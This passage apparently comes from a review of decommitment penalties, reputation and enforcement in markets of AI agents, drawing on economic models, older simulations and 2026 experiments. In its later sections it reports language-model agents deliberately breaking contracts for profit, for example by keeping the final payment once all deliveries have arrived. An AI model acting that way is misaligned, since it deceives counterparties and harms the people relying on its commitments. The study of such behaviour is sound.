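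Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. The level is its average rating, and the maturity is the amount of evidence behind that rating, with recent evidence counting most. An agent with perfect ratings from three customers has a high level and a low maturity. Raising either the level or the maturity brings in more business, and the gain is larger when the other is high. In the numerical examples, business is proportional to the square root of the product of level and maturity.

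Each period, the agent either operates honestly or makes a one-time deviation. If it is honest, it earns a fee on its business and chooses how much effort to put into quality, which costs money now and raises its reputation later. If it deviates, it takes a share of the money customers have entrusted to it, pays a restart cost, and begins again with almost no reputation.

In the paper's baseline, the fee is 6% and a thief can keep 70% of the money. To put this in dollars, suppose the most successful agent handles $100,000 a period, an agent with a new name handles $1,000, and restarting costs $5,000. Suppose also that reputations change so slowly that an agent can treat its business as constant. The table compares the present value of staying honest with the present value of stealing once and then working honestly under a new name.

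| Business per period | Discount factor | Stay honest | Steal and restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 0.90 | $12,000 | $9,540 |
| $80,000 | 0.90 | $48,000 | $51,540 |
| $20,000 | 0.95 | $24,000 | $10,140 |
| $80,000 | 0.95 | $96,000 | $52,140 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the smaller agent stays honest and the larger one steals. An honest agent earns 6 cents per period on each dollar of business, which makes that dollar worth 60 cents to it, while the same dollar is worth 70 cents to a thief. Extra reputation therefore makes theft more tempting, and above about $44,600 of business, theft is more profitable than honesty. With a discount factor of 0.95, each dollar is worth $1.20 to an honest agent, so extra reputation makes honesty more attractive.

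Reputation alone is enough in this setting if the fee divided by one minus the discount factor is larger than the share the agent can steal, and if restarting costs enough. If restarting were free, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 could open a new name every period and steal $700 each time. Agents with less than about $26,600 of business would then earn more by doing this than by working honestly. A restart cost above $640 would prevent this, because that is how much more an agent with a new name makes by stealing than by working for a period.

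In the model, agents with the best records are tempted to steal because customers entrust more money to agents with better records without checking whether theft has become worthwhile. *AgentValve* (2026) similarly warns about software buyers that turn a reputation score directly into a payment decision, since the score doesn't limit how much they put at risk. In the example with a discount factor of 0.90, limiting each agent to less than $44,600 of business would keep them all honest, but each customer would need to know how much the others had entrusted to the same agent.

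Gatta and colleagues also find that theft generally pays in more cases if the agent can keep its old name than if it has to start again under a new one. A single terrible rating does little damage to a long record. If each period's ratings make up 10% of the level, a theft lowers a level of 0.9 to 0.81, and the agent loses only about 5% of its business. A market should therefore not average a theft with ordinary ratings.

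A stake can remove the remaining temptation to steal. Suppose agents must post a stake equal to 10% of their business, and tying up that money costs them 3% a period. With a discount factor of 0.90, the agent with $80,000 of business now gets about $43,500 from stealing and $45,600 from honesty. Its $8,000 stake can be much smaller than the $56,000 it could take because the threat of losing future business provides most of the deterrence.

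But the stake also cuts the honest agent's margin from 6% to 5.7%. Gatta and colleagues prove that honest agents' effort falls or stays the same as the stake rises, because the extra business from a better reputation is less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Effort also tends to fall as the reputation's level rises, since an agent with excellent ratings gains little from improving them. It tends to rise with the reputation's maturity, because customers respond more to a rating backed by plenty of evidence.

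If tying up money is very expensive, a larger stake can make theft relatively more tempting. At a cost of 7.5% a period and a discount factor of 0.95, posting an extra dollar forever costs an honest agent $1.50, while a thief loses the dollar once. But when reputations change very slowly, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as the fee exceeds the cost of the stake, because the honest business is then worth more than all the money the agent could steal.

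### Who should carry the reputation

A reputation record could attach to one running copy of an agent, to the model it runs on, to the company that developed the model, or to the principal. Losing business deters a breach only if the loss falls on someone who could have prevented the breach.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with twins. Whenever Betty misbehaves, her sister Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of a model might resemble either pair, depending on whether they share goals.

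A running copy of an agent may exist for only one deal. It then has no future business to lose, and its principal can start another copy. An agent's name may also be for sale. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a public registry, ERC-8004, where each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. If a name is worth $190 to an honest owner and $300 to a thief, both gain when the owner sells it to the thief for $250. Customers should therefore treat a name that has changed hands as new.

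If the record attaches to the model, everyone who uses the model shares it. Suppose 1,000 principals run copies of one model, and one of them gains $100 from a breach that costs the users $190 in total. If the loss falls on them equally, that principal loses 19 cents, and the other 999 lose business over a contract they had nothing to do with. The model's record is still useful as information, because its copies may have the same faults. But copies differ in their instructions, tools and memory, and a new version may behave differently.

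Attaching the reputation record to an agent's developer gives the developer a reason to train models that keep their contracts. The developer has much less control over a principal who orders the agent to break one.

The principal seems the best party to penalize, because it usually gets the gain from a breach and can tell its agent to keep the contract. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes binding each agent to a human principal, so that others can see which agents belong together. If a principal runs 1,000 agents that each earn $10 a period, and customers shut out all of them after any breach, a single breach has to bring in more than $190,000 to be worthwhile. This rule would make one agent's honest mistake ruinous, so customers should probably react less harshly to isolated failures. The rule also deters a planned mass breach no better than separate records would.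 In both cases, if all 1,000 agents break their contracts at once, the principal profits when each gains more than $190.

Customers that are language models may not spread the blame this way. In the simulated populations of *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a scandal involving one member of a group harmed only that member. Market designers who want agents to share their principal's record would probably have to display the shared record to customers.

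Arbel and colleagues think that penalizing principals is not enough, because principals may be broke, out of reach or unable to predict what their agents will do. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that AIs run and humans own, with the owners' names on record. It would sign contracts with a digital certificate, and its reputation could outlast any AI copy inside it. The AIs in charge would have reason to protect the company because its assets would pay for the computing they need to pursue their goals. This depends on AI agents having fairly stable goals. Customers would also need to know which companies share an owner, or the owner could drop a disgraced company and start another.

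An agent can be linked to a principal without publishing the principal's name. Friedman and Resnick's certificates would keep the name private, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues for a legal procedure that can trace an agent's action to a specific principal when necessary. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity systems for agents as still at an early stage.

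### False ratings and retaliation

A reputation deters only if the record behind it is roughly true. Xiong and colleagues studied ratings of AI agents in the ERC-8004 registry on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from another account. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source.

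| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Two strangers may have used the same exchange, so a common source of money does not prove fraud. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. When an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

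On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90 out of 100. The registry also accepted almost any number as a rating, so a single entry of about −155,000 could reduce the average of an agent with 1,552 nearly perfect ratings to zero. Scoring agents by their median rating would prevent this, because an attacker would then need to post about half of all ratings. But it would not have helped much on Base, where flagged accounts had posted 92.6% of the ratings.

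At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a task. Requiring proof of payment would help, but *Anduin* (2026) points out that an attacker can pay itself. By passing $100 between its own accounts 100 times, it can create $10,000 of apparent sales for only the transaction fees. A 5% commission would raise the cost to about $500, but honest customers would pay it too. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account, and making ratings more expensive as their influence grows.

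*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) simulates lying and colluding reviewers to test a system in which agents attach evidence to their ratings. The system gives less weight to old ratings and treats scores based on few ratings with caution, which makes a convincing fake record harder to build. But a breach also counts for less as it ages, which brings back the problem of the agent that regains its trade after five periods.

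Honest customers may also keep quiet about bad experiences. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to post negative feedback when it was warranted, because they were apparently holding back for fear of getting some in return. After one mix-up, a seller sent a buyer a check for more than the purchase price and asked him not to post a negative comment.

Larger reputational penalties give agents more reason to pay victims not to leave bad ratings. An agent that would lose $190 from a bad rating gains by paying the victim any smaller amount to stay silent. A customer with no real complaint can also demand money by threatening to invent one. If a marketplace publishes both sides' ratings simultaneously, neither side can retaliate against a bad rating with another, but bribes and threats remain possible.

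Decommitment penalties make part of this easier, because the record can show whether a party performed, left and paid, or left without paying. If parties pay penalties through the marketplace, it can record the payments itself without relying on either side's opinion. Someone still has to judge disputes over whether a party that stayed in the contract did what it promised.

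## Simulations with programmed negotiating agents

The exact solutions for two parties do not extend to a market where dozens of agents sign contracts, leave them and sign new ones. Each agent would have to work out what all the others might do, which An and Lesser consider computationally intractable. Researchers instead programmed agents with simple negotiating strategies, had them trade many times under different penalty rules, and compared the results. Most of this work dates from 1998 to 2011, and the agents could use only the strategies their designers had written.

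### How agents can keep leaving forever

With more than two agents, contract exits can form a cycle. Suppose three haulage firms each have a half-empty truck and want to share a trip with one other firm.

| Partners | First firm's gain | Second firm's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | $300 | $200 |
| B and C | $300 | $200 |
| C and A | $300 | $200 |

A and B sign first. B can earn $100 more with C, which has no partner and accepts, so B leaves A. C now earns $200 but can get $300 from A, so it leaves B. Then A leaves C for B, and the three firms are back where they started before any truck has moved. Each contract was worth $500 in total to its two parties, so the switching gained nothing.

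A $50 penalty does not stop the cycle, because a firm still gains $50 from each exit after paying it. In each round, every firm pays one penalty and receives one. A penalty above $100 would stop the cycle, but it would also prevent useful exits from which a firm gains less than the penalty.

The rising penalties that Sandholm and Lesser recommend can also stop the cycle if they rise from the day the market opens rather than from the day each contract is signed. Suppose one firm leaves its contract each day and the penalty rises by $20 a day. If the penalty rises from the day of signing, each exit costs only $20, because every contract is a day old when a firm leaves it, and the cycle never ends. If it rises from the day the market opens, leaving costs $20 on the first day and $100 on the fifth, when it is no longer worthwhile.

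In the simulations in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents* (Andersson and Sandholm, 1998), penalties that rose with a global clock, shared by the whole market, prevented infinite loops, while a local clock for each contract could not guarantee this. The agents were myopic: they took any step that made them immediately better off. A haulage firm that looked one step further ahead might see that its new partner was about to decommit too.

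A drawback of the global clock is that two firms that sign on the fifth day immediately face a $100 penalty for backing out, before they have had time to learn whether the contract suits them.

### Low penalties, but not zero

Andersson and Sandholm also compared leveled-commitment contracts, which let an agent exit by paying a penalty, with full-commitment contracts of the same type. The leveled-commitment contracts produced significantly higher social welfare, the total payoff of all the agents. The method of setting penalties made only a minor difference. This fits the two-party calculations, in which a penalty somewhat above or below the ideal reduced the pair's payoff only slightly.

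*Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2001) reports a second set of simulations, which varied the agents as well as the penalties. Agents were either myopic or looked ahead, and they tried to maximize either their own profit or the total profit. In every setting, the best penalties were low but above zero. The choice of penalty mattered less when agents looked ahead.

Surprisingly, when penalties were low, selfish myopic agents reached a higher total more quickly than cooperative myopic ones. A possible explanation is that a cooperative myopic agent refuses any step that lowers the total now, even if that step would lead to a higher total later. A selfish agent takes such a step whenever it profits, so it is less likely to get stuck at a low total.

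### Trucks that are nearly full

Being able to back out of a contract benefits some agents more than others. 't Hoen, van Bragt and La Poutré (2002) simulated competing transport companies whose agents bid for loads in parallel auctions in *Bidding with decommitment in a multi-agent transportation model*. Each truck could handle several contracts at once. The companies made significantly higher profits when their agents could back out of a load and postpone it to a more suitable time.

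In a later version, 't Hoen and La Poutré (2004) found that backing out was clearly the better strategy only for an agent close to capacity. An agent whose truck has room can accept a new $90 load without dropping anything. If the truck is full, the agent might have to drop a $50 load to take the new one, and with a $15 penalty it would gain $25. A principal whose agent has plenty of spare capacity should therefore not pay much for the right to back out.

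't Hoen and La Poutré also found that the relative benefit grew as they made the simulation more complex, and they regard their results as a lower bound on the gains in practice. This seems optimistic, because real haulage differs from the simulation in more ways than complexity. The reported gains are also only the companies' profits, which don't include the harm to customers whose loads were delayed.

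### Buying a complete set

A principal may need several things, some of which are useless without the others. *Strategic agents for multi-resource negotiation* (An, Lesser and Sim, 2010) simulated buyers that gained nothing unless they obtained every resource on a list. The buyers negotiated with many sellers at once, and either side could leave an agreement within four rounds of signing it.

In the main experiments, the penalty was 6% of the price, multiplied by the square root of the fraction of the four rounds that had passed. For a resource priced at $100, leaving the contract cost $3 after one round and $6 after four. Because this penalty runs on a local clock, it can permit cycles of exit, but each buyer's negotiating deadline kept them from continuing forever.

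The researchers designed a strategy in which the buyer set a separate deadline for each resource according to its scarcity, adjusted its maximum price for each as negotiations went on, and signed backup contracts when it predicted that sellers would leave. They compared it with three simpler strategies in more than a million runs. In the table, a utility of 1 would mean the buyer got everything at its opening price.

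| Buyer's strategy | Obtained the whole set | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three parts | 59% | 0.206 |
| No backup contracts | 43% | 0.144 |
| Best of the simpler strategies | 27% | 0.033 |
| Worst of the simpler strategies | 25% | 0.019 |

Backup contracts made a large difference, although the full strategy signed only 1.34 agreements per resource on average. When supply was between 50% and 70% of demand, one of the simpler strategies often lost money because it secured only some of the resources it needed and then had to pay penalties or buy resources it could not use.

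A buyer also needs to judge which sellers are likely to leave. On average, the new strategy assigned a probability of 77% to what the seller actually did, compared with 38% for an older formula. A party in the two-party game needs the same kind of estimate, but here the agents used a rule of thumb that the researchers had tuned by experiment.

All the buyers had the same right to leave, so these results measure the value of using that right skillfully. They do not measure how the buyers would have done under full commitment.

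### Renting computers

*Automated Negotiation with Decommitment for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Cloud Computing* (An, Lesser and colleagues, 2010) compared a market in which agents negotiate contracts and can pay to leave them with other ways of running a market. Between 5 and 20 providers rented out computing resources. Buyers arrived over time, each with a task that needed two to six kinds of resource during the same period. The researchers ran over 5,000 experiments for each combination of settings.

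A buyer that could rent everything from one provider proposed a penalty equal to the value of its task minus the price. For a $1,000 task and a $600 rental, the penalty was $400, which is what the buyer would lose if it could not finish the task. A buyer that had to combine resources from several providers proposed penalties of about 5% of each price.

Social welfare was about 13% higher than under the other systems tested, which included auctions run by each buyer and fixed prices like those Amazon charged for cloud computing. It was 11% higher than under a central auction that collected requests from many buyers. The advantage grew with the number of resources each buyer needed.

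More buyers completed their tasks under auctions and low fixed prices than under negotiation. But when resources were scarce, a provider using those systems could commit a machine to a low-value task just before a more valuable one arrived. Under negotiation, the provider could pay a penalty to leave the first contract and take the more valuable task. Some principals therefore lost a booking they would have kept under another system, although the total value was higher.

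It is unclear how much of the 13% came from paid exit, because the other systems lacked both paid exit and bargaining. A version in which agents bargained but could not leave their contracts would allow a cleaner comparison. The researchers found that the advantage shrank when buyers could negotiate long before their tasks began, since sellers had more time to abandon early agreements.

Each buyer in this simulation tried to hold two sets of agreements, either of which could complete its task, and dropped the spare set when the task started. With a 5% penalty, dropping a spare set priced at $600 cost only $30. Buyers could also cancel tentative agreements for free before confirming them, although providers had to keep capacity available until then.

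An and colleagues checked whether agents would gain by changing strategy. They tried buyers with one set of agreements or three, agents that waited until the last moment to leave, and sellers that accepted more bookings than they could serve. None of these changes helped the agents that made them. But the researchers also wrote these alternatives by hand, so an agent that searched more widely might find something better.

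The results depended only moderately on what the agents knew. When agents had to estimate demand and supply from the requests and bids they received, negotiation still beat the other systems by 10%. When buyers believed resources cost less than half their true cost, welfare under negotiation fell by 6%.

### Letting agents set the penalty

The cloud market let buyers propose their own penalties, an idea that Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings (2001) had explored earlier in *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents*. They designed agents for a grid world, a simple simulated space divided into squares. The agents decided when to work together and when to drop a contract for a better opportunity. Their commitments could be total, partial or loose, with three kinds of sanction for leaving. The researchers hypothesized that agents would coordinate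 better if they could adjust both the commitment and the sanction to their circumstances.

An and Lesser measured the value of such freedom in a market of 2 to 20 buyers and 2 to 20 suppliers. Each buyer had one task, which would cost it 50 to 100 to do itself but would cost a supplier only 0 to 50. In each round, one randomly chosen buyer met one supplier and proposed a price and a penalty that either side would owe if it left the contract. The supplier could only accept or refuse the offer, which is all that "negotiated" means here.

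The table gives the agents' total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost, so lower numbers are better and 1 is perfect. In the last column, each agent was randomly assigned to be either myopic or forward-looking.

| Penalty | All myopic | All looking ahead | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the buyer | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
| 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
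| 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 | 3.26 |
| 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.17 |

Penalties that the buyers set themselves gave ratios 12% to 15% lower than the best penalty set from outside. Agents left contracts four times as often with no penalty as with a penalty of 10.

Even ratios of 2 or 3 can come from small losses. If one buyer faces ten suppliers, the cheapest might do the job for 4. If the buyer settles for a supplier whose cost is 12, the ratio is 3, although the buyer would have spent at least 50 doing the job itself. The ratios stayed below 2 when there were equal numbers of buyers and suppliers.

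Negotiation itself may not have produced the improvement. The myopic buyers set the penalty with a fixed formula, 50 × (the buyer's own cost − the price) ÷ the buyer's own cost. A buyer with a cost of 80 that offered 40 would set a penalty of 25, and would lose 40 if the supplier left and it had to do the job itself. If it offered 60, the penalty would be 12.5 and the loss would be 20. The formula always set the penalty between half and all of the buyer's loss.

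This is close to the rule from the two-party theory that a penalty should match the other side's loss. The penalties set from outside did not follow that rule, because a fixed penalty ignores the loss, and a percentage of the price gives less to a buyer with a cheap contract, who has more to lose. A market operator that set penalties according to likely losses might do as well as the buyers did, but An and Lesser did not test this.

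The forward-looking buyers had no such formula and instead searched possible prices and penalties for the pair with the lowest expected cost. They too attached higher penalties to cheaper contracts. In a separate two-party simulation, An and Lesser found that the total payoff was close to the maximum even when the agent making the offer considered only its own payoff.

Individual buyers also had a reason to reject a standard penalty. When seven buyers with the same cost competed, each using a different penalty rule, the myopic buyer that chose its own penalties had an average cost of 40.2. The next best buyer used a fixed penalty of 20 and averaged 43.7, while the buyer with no penalty averaged 65.3.

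The market as a whole was less efficient when agents looked ahead. Forward-looking suppliers turned down deals in the hope of better ones, and buyers made 27% more contracts when all the agents were myopic. But when forward-looking and myopic buyers competed, the forward-looking ones had lower costs. Each principal would therefore want an agent that looks ahead, even though principals as a group could do better with myopic agents.

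### If some penalties go unpaid

In all these simulations, the software detected every withdrawal, and the agent that withdrew always paid the penalty. A supplier could do the job or openly withdraw, but it could not deliver poor work and claim to have fulfilled the contract.

An and Lesser's table gives a rough idea of how much unpaid penalties would matter. A penalty of 20 that agents expect to pay only half the time deters them about as much as a penalty of 10 that they always pay. Among myopic agents, reducing the penalty from 20 to 10 would raise the cost ratio only from 2.53 to 2.62. If nobody ever paid, the ratio would rise to 3.84. A fair amount of nonpayment would probably do a market little harm, provided it was spread evenly.

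An agent that collects penalties from others but never pays its own could leave any contract for free, while the other parties would still have to pay to leave. The runs with no penalty do not cover this case, because both sides could leave for free.

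## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike agents in the older simulations, a language-model agent can break a contract without announcing it, for example by skipping a payment or delivering half an order. Several experiments from 2026 put such agents in situations where breaking a promise is profitable. None let an agent leave a contract for a fee agreed in advance, so they test decommitment penalties only indirectly. They show how agents behave when breach has no fixed price, when one side may leave without paying, and when software enforces the deal.

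### Contracts that nobody enforces

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues tested agents in ContractSim, a simulated supply business. In the main version, a caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes, and makes pizza, pasta and soup for one customer. The contract runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays in the six odd weeks and the caterer delivers in the five even ones. In the hardest settings, ingredient prices vary, food spoils, and up to half of an order may fail to arrive. Only the caterer sees these problems. Once the contract has started, the two sides cannot talk or renegotiate, and neither can get money back.

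The agents first negotiated contracts with each other, reaching agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side no better off than it would have been without a deal. Under nearly a quarter of the contracts, even a well-run caterer had more than a 5% chance of failing to deliver. The agents added clauses for such events when told to, but these did little to make the contracts easier to keep. A way out of the contract would have been useful to many of the agents' principals.

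To study breach separately from negotiation, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and gave them to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They prompted the models to maximize their own gain. Each model played against programs, including a cooperative one that kept to the contract until it saw the other side break it. Of the 4,860 games, 3,240 had a model on one side, and the rest were between two programs, as a benchmark. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract with the cooperative program.

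| Agent | Broke the contract as customer | Broke the contract as caterer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |
| Cooperative program | 0% | 3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until all the food had arrived, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold, and then kept the last payment. Sol gained about $166 from the contract on average, compared with about $144 for an honest customer. If the last payment came before the last delivery, the caterer would be tempted to skip the delivery instead. A deposit from the customer that was larger than the last payment would remove the customer's temptation to keep that payment.

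Claude Opus 5.5 classified the breaches by cause, based on the models' reasoning. On average across the three models, it judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches deliberate. This figure excludes 64 breaches with no usable reasoning. Sol committed 63 of them, so the figure for Sol covers only 99 of its 162 breaches.

The caterers' breaches were more mixed. Of Claude Opus 5's breaches, 89% were deliberate, compared with only 28% of Gemini's, most of which happened because it ran out of ingredients or cash. The customer can't tell a deliberate breach from an unintended one, because the food doesn't arrive in either case. This is an argument for a penalty that doesn't depend on the reason for the breach.

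The researchers set the chance that a well-run caterer could keep the contract at values from 55% to 95%, and breaches were common at all of them. This suggests that the models did not break contracts mainly because they were hard to keep.

They also rewrote the hardest low-value catering game in two other versions, one about hotel cleaning with every sum multiplied by 100, and one about renting AI computing with every sum multiplied by 1,000. The next table shows averages over both roles and all the programs the models faced, including ones that never cooperated or never retaliated.

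| Agent | Catering | Hotel cleaning | AI computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 63% | 70% |

Sajja and colleagues treat these results as broadly consistent across settings, but Claude Opus 5 broke far more contracts when the business was AI computing. The scenario and the sums of money changed together, so it is unclear which led to the increase. A principal should probably test an agent on deals like those it will make.

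### The caterer that compared two losses

One Claude Opus 5 caterer made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients. It then stopped on purpose, having worked out that it would lose less by giving up the payment than by doing the work. A party to a leveled-commitment contract makes the same comparison, but the caterer's only penalty was the payment it gave up, and nobody had set that payment with the customer's loss in mind.

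Suppose the last payment is $10, the ingredients cost $14, and the food is worth $21 to the customer. The caterer saves $4 by not delivering, and the customer loses the $11 it would have gained. With a decommitment penalty of $11, the caterer would deliver unless the ingredients cost more than $21, in which case not delivering is better for the two of them together.

Some ContractSim contracts had a clause closer to a price for breach. If the caterer delivered too little, the customer could deduct the contract price of the missing food from its next payment. The shortfall was excused as long as the next delivery was complete.

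This clause differs from a decommitment penalty in two ways. First, the deduction only means that the caterer isn't paid for food it didn't deliver. A customer that values a pizza at $12 and pays $8 for it gets the $8 back but still loses the $4 it would have gained. Second, the deduction doesn't release the caterer, which still owes the next delivery in full. Breaches stayed common with this clause, but that is only weak evidence of how the models would treat a penalty that covered the customer's whole loss.

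ContractSim could test this with only a small change. The same 180 contracts could name a fee for each side, set below, at or above what the other side would lose. The researchers could then count how often the models stay, pay to leave, or break the contract without paying. The older simulations ruled out that last choice.

### Telling agents to keep their contracts

The researchers also tried adding a sentence or two to the prompt. In one version, they told the agent not to be the first to break the contract, and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that the game would be repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. With these instructions, the models broke only 3% to 13% of their contracts. Telling them only to plan for several possible outcomes had no significant effect.

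The agents responded to a description of lost business in their prompt and never experienced the loss itself. An agent might react less to a real loss of reputation that its instructions don't mention, so it seems sensible for principals to put a contract's penalty terms in the agent's prompt.

Keeping contracts was expensive under both kinds of instruction. The customers' results fell toward those of the honest program, and the caterers' results fell well below the program's. The models were apparently worse than the program at buying ingredients, so they paid more to keep the same promises. A caterer's agent that must never break a contract has to keep making pizza even at a loss, and the option to pay to leave would limit that loss.

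A principal also has a reason to leave the instruction out, because including it means giving up the profit from breaking contracts while other principals keep theirs. Sajja and colleagues conclude that contracts between agents will need real institutional incentives, without which both principals and agents may favor breach.

The models were better at detecting when the other side had stopped performing, though some were slow. When the customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol bought no ingredients and lost nothing, while Claude Opus 5 lost $19.60 on average before it gave up. As a customer, Claude Opus 5 also kept to the payment schedule in 22% of its turns after the caterer broke the contract. A rule requiring a party to give notice when it leaves would help agents like this one, because they would not have to infer that the contract was over.

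### An option that the buyer can ignore

ContractSim did not let the parties renegotiate, but real parties often can. Yao, Ye and colleagues tested whether a contract still protects a seller's preparations when the buyer can renegotiate the price (*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, 2026).

In their game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine to one buyer's needs. The machine is worth $22,000 to the buyer if adapted and $10,000 if not, and nobody else wants it. Adapting it therefore adds $12,000 of value for $8,000, a joint gain of $4,000. But if they settle the price afterwards, the buyer can offer only $1,000. The seller has already spent the $8,000, so it does better to accept and lose $7,000 than to refuse and lose $8,000. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the machine.

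An option contract solves the problem. It lets the buyer purchase the machine for $15,000 after seeing whether the seller has adapted it. If the buyer declines, no sale can take place. The buyer will pay $15,000 for a machine worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting the machine and nothing otherwise. In the renegotiable version, a buyer that declines the option may make a new offer. It can therefore decline, offer $1,000 for the adapted machine, and leave the seller in the same position as without a contract.

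Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played this game in 96 invented business settings. The numbers came from Hoppe and Schmitz's (2011) laboratory experiment with people, which used euros. The table compares how often the two sides took part and how often the seller adapted.

| Contract | Pairs of people | Pairs of agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no other sale possible | 90.9% | 100% |
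| Option at 15, buyer may make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |

Unlike the people, the agents did what game theory predicts for selfish players. Under the fixed price, every buyer agent refused to sign because it expected to pay $15,000 for a machine worth $10,000.

The result held up well when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit, described the rules in plain language without formulas, stopped telling the agents that the deal was a one-off, and tried a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across all versions in which the buyer set the price and there was no binding option, only 2 of 5,194 sellers adapted the machine. When the researchers changed the option price so that adapting would lose money, 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt, so the agents were not simply recalling that options protect investment.

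One explanation for the human result is that a price written in a contract makes people feel entitled to it. A seller who has $15,000 in mind may reject an offer of $1,000 out of anger, and a buyer who expects this will offer more. To test for this in the models, the researchers told 768 seller agents that they had already paid for the adaptation and that the buyer was now offering either a token price or half of what they had spent, and all of them accepted.

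Buyers were nearly as consistent. Those with no earlier conversation offered at most $1,000 for the adapted machine. Claude Opus 5.5 buyers that had already played the first part of the game sometimes offered more. They offered at least the cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option, but such offers were still far too rare to make adapting worthwhile.

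The people and the agents took part in separate studies under different conditions, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. The agents could not exchange messages, bargain over several rounds or meet again. Being able to do any of these might make a renegotiable contract more useful.

The renegotiable option did not help when the buyer made the final offer, and it did harm when the seller made it. When the seller named the price and there was no contract, every seller adapted the machine, because it could then charge about $22,000. With the option, none did. The buyer would have used the option to get the adapted machine for $15,000, leaving the seller $7,000, which was less than the roughly $10,000 the seller could charge for the unadapted machine.

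### What this means for penalties that can be renegotiated

Suppose, using the same numbers, that the buyer in this game agrees to pay $15,000 but can leave the contract by paying the seller a decommitment penalty. If the contract allows a new offer after the buyer leaves, assume the buyer offers almost nothing and the seller accepts, as the agents did.

| Penalty | After the buyer leaves | Seller's gain if it adapts | Seller's gain if it does not |
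| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 | buyer may make a new offer | −$5,000 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | buyer may make a new offer | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| $3,000 | no sale is possible | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | no sale is possible | $7,000 | $15,000 |

If the buyer can leave and then buy the same machine cheaply, the seller collects the penalty whether it adapts or not, so adapting only costs it money. A larger penalty makes the seller richer but doesn't change this. If leaving is final, a penalty below $5,000 works. The buyer then leaves when the machine is not adapted and stays when it is. Above $5,000, the buyer would rather take the unadapted machine than pay to leave, so the seller has no reason to adapt it. (A buyer that foresaw this would not sign.)

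When preparation benefits the other side, a penalty therefore protects it only if the party that pays the penalty cannot come back for the same goods. This is hard to guarantee, because even if a marketplace refused to process a second sale between the two, they could complete it somewhere else, or the buyer could return under another name. Yao and colleagues did not test whether parties can commit their agents to such a rule. The problem is smaller when the preparation benefits the party that pays for it, for example by lowering the seller's own costs. In theory, options and damages can then protect the preparation even if the parties renegotiate.

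Because the sellers accept any positive offer, buyers can also avoid part of a penalty that is expensive to collect. Suppose a buyer owes $2,000 and collecting it would cost the seller $1,800, leaving $200. If the buyer offers $250, an agent that compares only the two sums will accept. A person might refuse out of principle, and a buyer that expected this would be more likely to pay in full. For agents like these, the market should take the penalty automatically from money it already holds, so that the buyer cannot negotiate it down.

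### Promises that software carries out

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that relied on each other's promises with agents whose contracts took effect automatically. The test, CT-Bench, is a two-player board game in which each player crosses a board of sixteen squares and gives up a chip of the square's color for every move. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so on many boards they need each other's help. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

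In the main version, players help each other through promises. One agrees to pay for the other's move onto a blue square later, perhaps in return for help with a red one. When the time comes, it can refuse. Before the game starts, the players may also negotiate a contract. The researchers tried three kinds:

- In a code-enforced contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for. A language model turns the agreement into a list, both players confirm it, and the program transfers the chips when a player reaches a listed square.
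- In a natural-language contract, the negotiation itself serves as the contract. A language model rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move. If so, the program transfers the chip.
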